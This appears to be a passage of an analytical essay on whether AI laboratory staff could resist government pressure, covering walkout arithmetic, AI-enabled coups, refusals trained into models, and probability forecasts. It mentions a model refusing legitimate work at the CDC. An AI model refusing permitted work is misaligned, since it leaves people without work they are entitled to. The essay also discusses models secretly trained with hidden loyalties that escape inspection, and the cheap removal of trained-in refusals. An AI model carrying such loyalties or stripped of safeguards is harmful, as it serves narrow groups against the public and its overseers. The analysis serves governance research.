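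Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling implies for the staff. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. Computing power is growing no faster than before, so the methods must be improving about two to three times as fast as they were.

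Cotra then assumes that progress on methods depends equally on researchers' labour, L, and on computing power for experiments, C, so that

rate of progress ∝ √(L × C).

If C stays the same, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find, so Cotra roughly estimates that AI now lets each researcher do about ten days' work in one. Anthropic's employees informally estimate about twelve.

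The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a walkout would slow progress. If half the researchers left, progress on methods would fall to √0.5, or about 71 per cent, of its previous rate. If nine out of ten left and AI made the remaining researchers ten times as productive, they could do as much work as the whole staff had done without AI. The company would still fall behind a rival that had kept its staff, but a government that controlled all the laboratories might not care.

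However, the formula treats researchers as interchangeable, which the weapons designers would have denied. If only ten people understand how to train a model, losing those ten could stop the work, while losing 200 others might hardly matter. A walkout's effect would then depend mainly on who left, as Alex Turner assumed when he focused on Jeff Dean.

The two arguments lead to very different estimates of how long staff will keep their leverage. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. If AI researchers are more like weapons designers, replacing them could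 take five to ten years. jhallard thinks the last fifty or so people might even keep their leverage indefinitely.

The faster timetable should be taken seriously, but METR's figures come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and choosing which experiments to run is not a task of that kind. If a leading laboratory lost most of its senior researchers at the end of 2027, there is perhaps a 60 per cent chance that the loss would still set it back by at least six months. By the end of 2029, the chance is perhaps 30 per cent. Ordinary engineers will probably lose their leverage sooner, and some already have.

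All this applies only to the next model, because a government that had seized the current model's weights could run it with a small technical staff.

### AI-enabled coups

Automation could weaken resistance outside the laboratories too. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials. If AI could do those people's work, their refusal would no longer stop a coup.

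They describe three dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal to the leader personally. Someone could secretly train a model to serve one person or group, and inspectors could fail to notice. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

With AI that could teach, Quisling could have dismissed Norway's teachers and still kept the schools open.

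Laboratory staff are well placed to prevent a secret loyalty, because somebody has to train it into the model. One engineer who notices and speaks out could be enough to stop it. But if AI does most of the training and checking, fewer people will have the chance to notice. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend inspecting models for secret loyalties and sharing access to the most capable systems among several independent bodies.

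The argument depends on AI that can replace large numbers of officials and soldiers, and current systems cannot do that. A coup would still need people to hold buildings and arrest opponents. But AI can already do some of the work of analysts and censors, so a government could need fewer willing people well before it could do without them.

### Refusals trained into models

A laboratory can also train a model to refuse certain requests, so the refusal does not depend on who still works there. This refusal is part of the model's weights, unlike a filter, which is a separate program that screens requests.

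A model's refusal works better than a staff protest in one respect. In Granovetter's model of riots, each person waits for others to act, but every copy of an AI model has the same training, and none has a salary or a family to lose. That uniformity is also a weakness. The occupiers of Norway had to pressure thousands of teachers, most of whom held out, but engineers with access to a model's weights can train a refusal out of it once and then install the altered version everywhere. Researchers have repeatedly removed refusals from openly released models at little cost.

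A government could use a contract to get a model's refusals removed. Google, for example, has promised to adjust its safety settings on request. A government could also try ordering the company to remove them, as the Pentagon does in jhallard's scenario, though American courts have not settled whether officials can force a company to make a version without refusals. If the government had the weights and a few capable engineers, it could remove the refusals without the company's agreement.

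Refusals by models also worsen the accountability problem. A few employees decide what the model will refuse to do, and an officer in an emergency cannot appeal to them. A model usually cannot check who is asking or why, so it may refuse legitimate work, as Claude did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

The easiest refusals to defend would cover only plainly illegal acts, such as helping to arrest legislators or cancel an election, and the laboratory would publish them and apply them to every customer. They would not stop a determined government for long, but officials would have to tell someone to remove them, and that person could refuse or inform a court or a newspaper. This protection would weaken as AI took over the training.

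### Predictions for four kinds of pressure

The probabilities below are judgments based on a handful of cases. They assume that the pressure comes from the American government before AI can do most of a laboratory's research.

| Kind of pressure | Most common responses | Prediction | Probability | Main historical case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Compliance, with letters from a minority | Fewer than 1% of a large laboratory's staff resign over the terms within a year | 90% | Szilard's petition, 1945 |
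| Exclusion by nationality or clearance | Departure by those excluded, compliance by their colleagues | If the rule lasts six months, officials exempt some especially valuable people | 75% | German dismissals, 1933–35 |
| Lawful public ownership | Accommodation and lobbying | More than half the technical staff are still there after a year | 65% | The American atomic programme, 1945–46 |
| Seizure by a government breaking the law | Compliance, with a larger minority refusing | Fewer than a fifth of the staff openly refuse in the first month | 60% | Russia, 2022 |

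The prediction about contracts is the safest. Most of the scientists who signed Szilard's petition stayed at work until the war ended, and Google's staff also objected but stayed in 2026. The prediction could fail if a rival offered to hire everyone who left, as Microsoft did for OpenAI's staff in 2023. Even then, the Pentagon would probably find another supplier.

Exclusion would affect foreign staff first, and their colleagues would probably do little to help them. In Germany only 0.7 per cent of university teachers gave up their posts for political reasons when they could have stayed. There is about an 85 per cent chance that fewer than one in twenty unaffected staff would resign in solidarity. Exemptions are likely because employers would ask for them, as powerful patrons did for Friedrich Tobler, and because officials would not want to lose the best people to another country.

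Germany is a poor guide to how many excluded researchers would emigrate, because its Jewish scholars faced persecution and, later, murder if they stayed. A foreign AI researcher could often move to less restricted work in the United States, so changing jobs would probably be more common than emigrating. A rule that also ended people's visas would force many more to leave.

Under lawful public ownership, many staff would see the government's authority as legitimate, as most Manhattan Project scientists did. Staff would also have an incentive to influence the new law. In 1945 scientists lobbied Congress and helped win civilian control of atomic energy. There is about an 80 per cent chance that AI researchers would organise a similar campaign.

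The comparison is weakest on pay. Wartime physicists did not give up fortunes to work for the government. If a public laboratory paid ordinary government salaries, many AI researchers would leave regardless of their views on public ownership, and the prediction in the table would probably fail.

Lawful ownership could also make a later abuse of power easier. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists authoritarian power grabs among the failures that a US national AI project would have to avoid. It rates such a project's risk of locking in a harmful political order as high, compared with medium if private companies continue much as they do now. These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgments, and both favour an international halt to advanced AI development. But the loyalty investigations under the Atomic Energy Act are evidence that a lawful public programme can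 involve coercion.

The prediction about an illegal seizure is the least certain, because the historical cases differ widely. About 1 per cent of Italian professors refused the oath, and antiwar signatories amounted to at most about 2 per cent of Russia's researchers, but in Norway at least two-thirds of the teachers refused. The Norwegian teachers had prepared for months and could offer to go on teaching. AI staff would probably have only days to prepare, and the government would want the work they were refusing to do.

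More AI laboratory staff might refuse than in Russia, because many are rich and the illegality would be recent and obvious. They can also organise quickly, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023, though no police force was threatening them. If staff at several laboratories had agreed beforehand on what they would not do, as the Norwegian teachers had, the chance that fewer than a fifth would refuse might fall to about 40 per cent.

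Some people would probably try quiet sabotage, but logs and automated monitoring would make it dangerous, and nobody could count the attempts. Emigration would depend on whether the government closed the borders. Even a mass refusal to work would probably not stop the government from using the models it had seized. There is about an 85 per cent chance that it could run them for at least several months. The refusal would do more to delay the next model, if the laboratory still needed people to build it.
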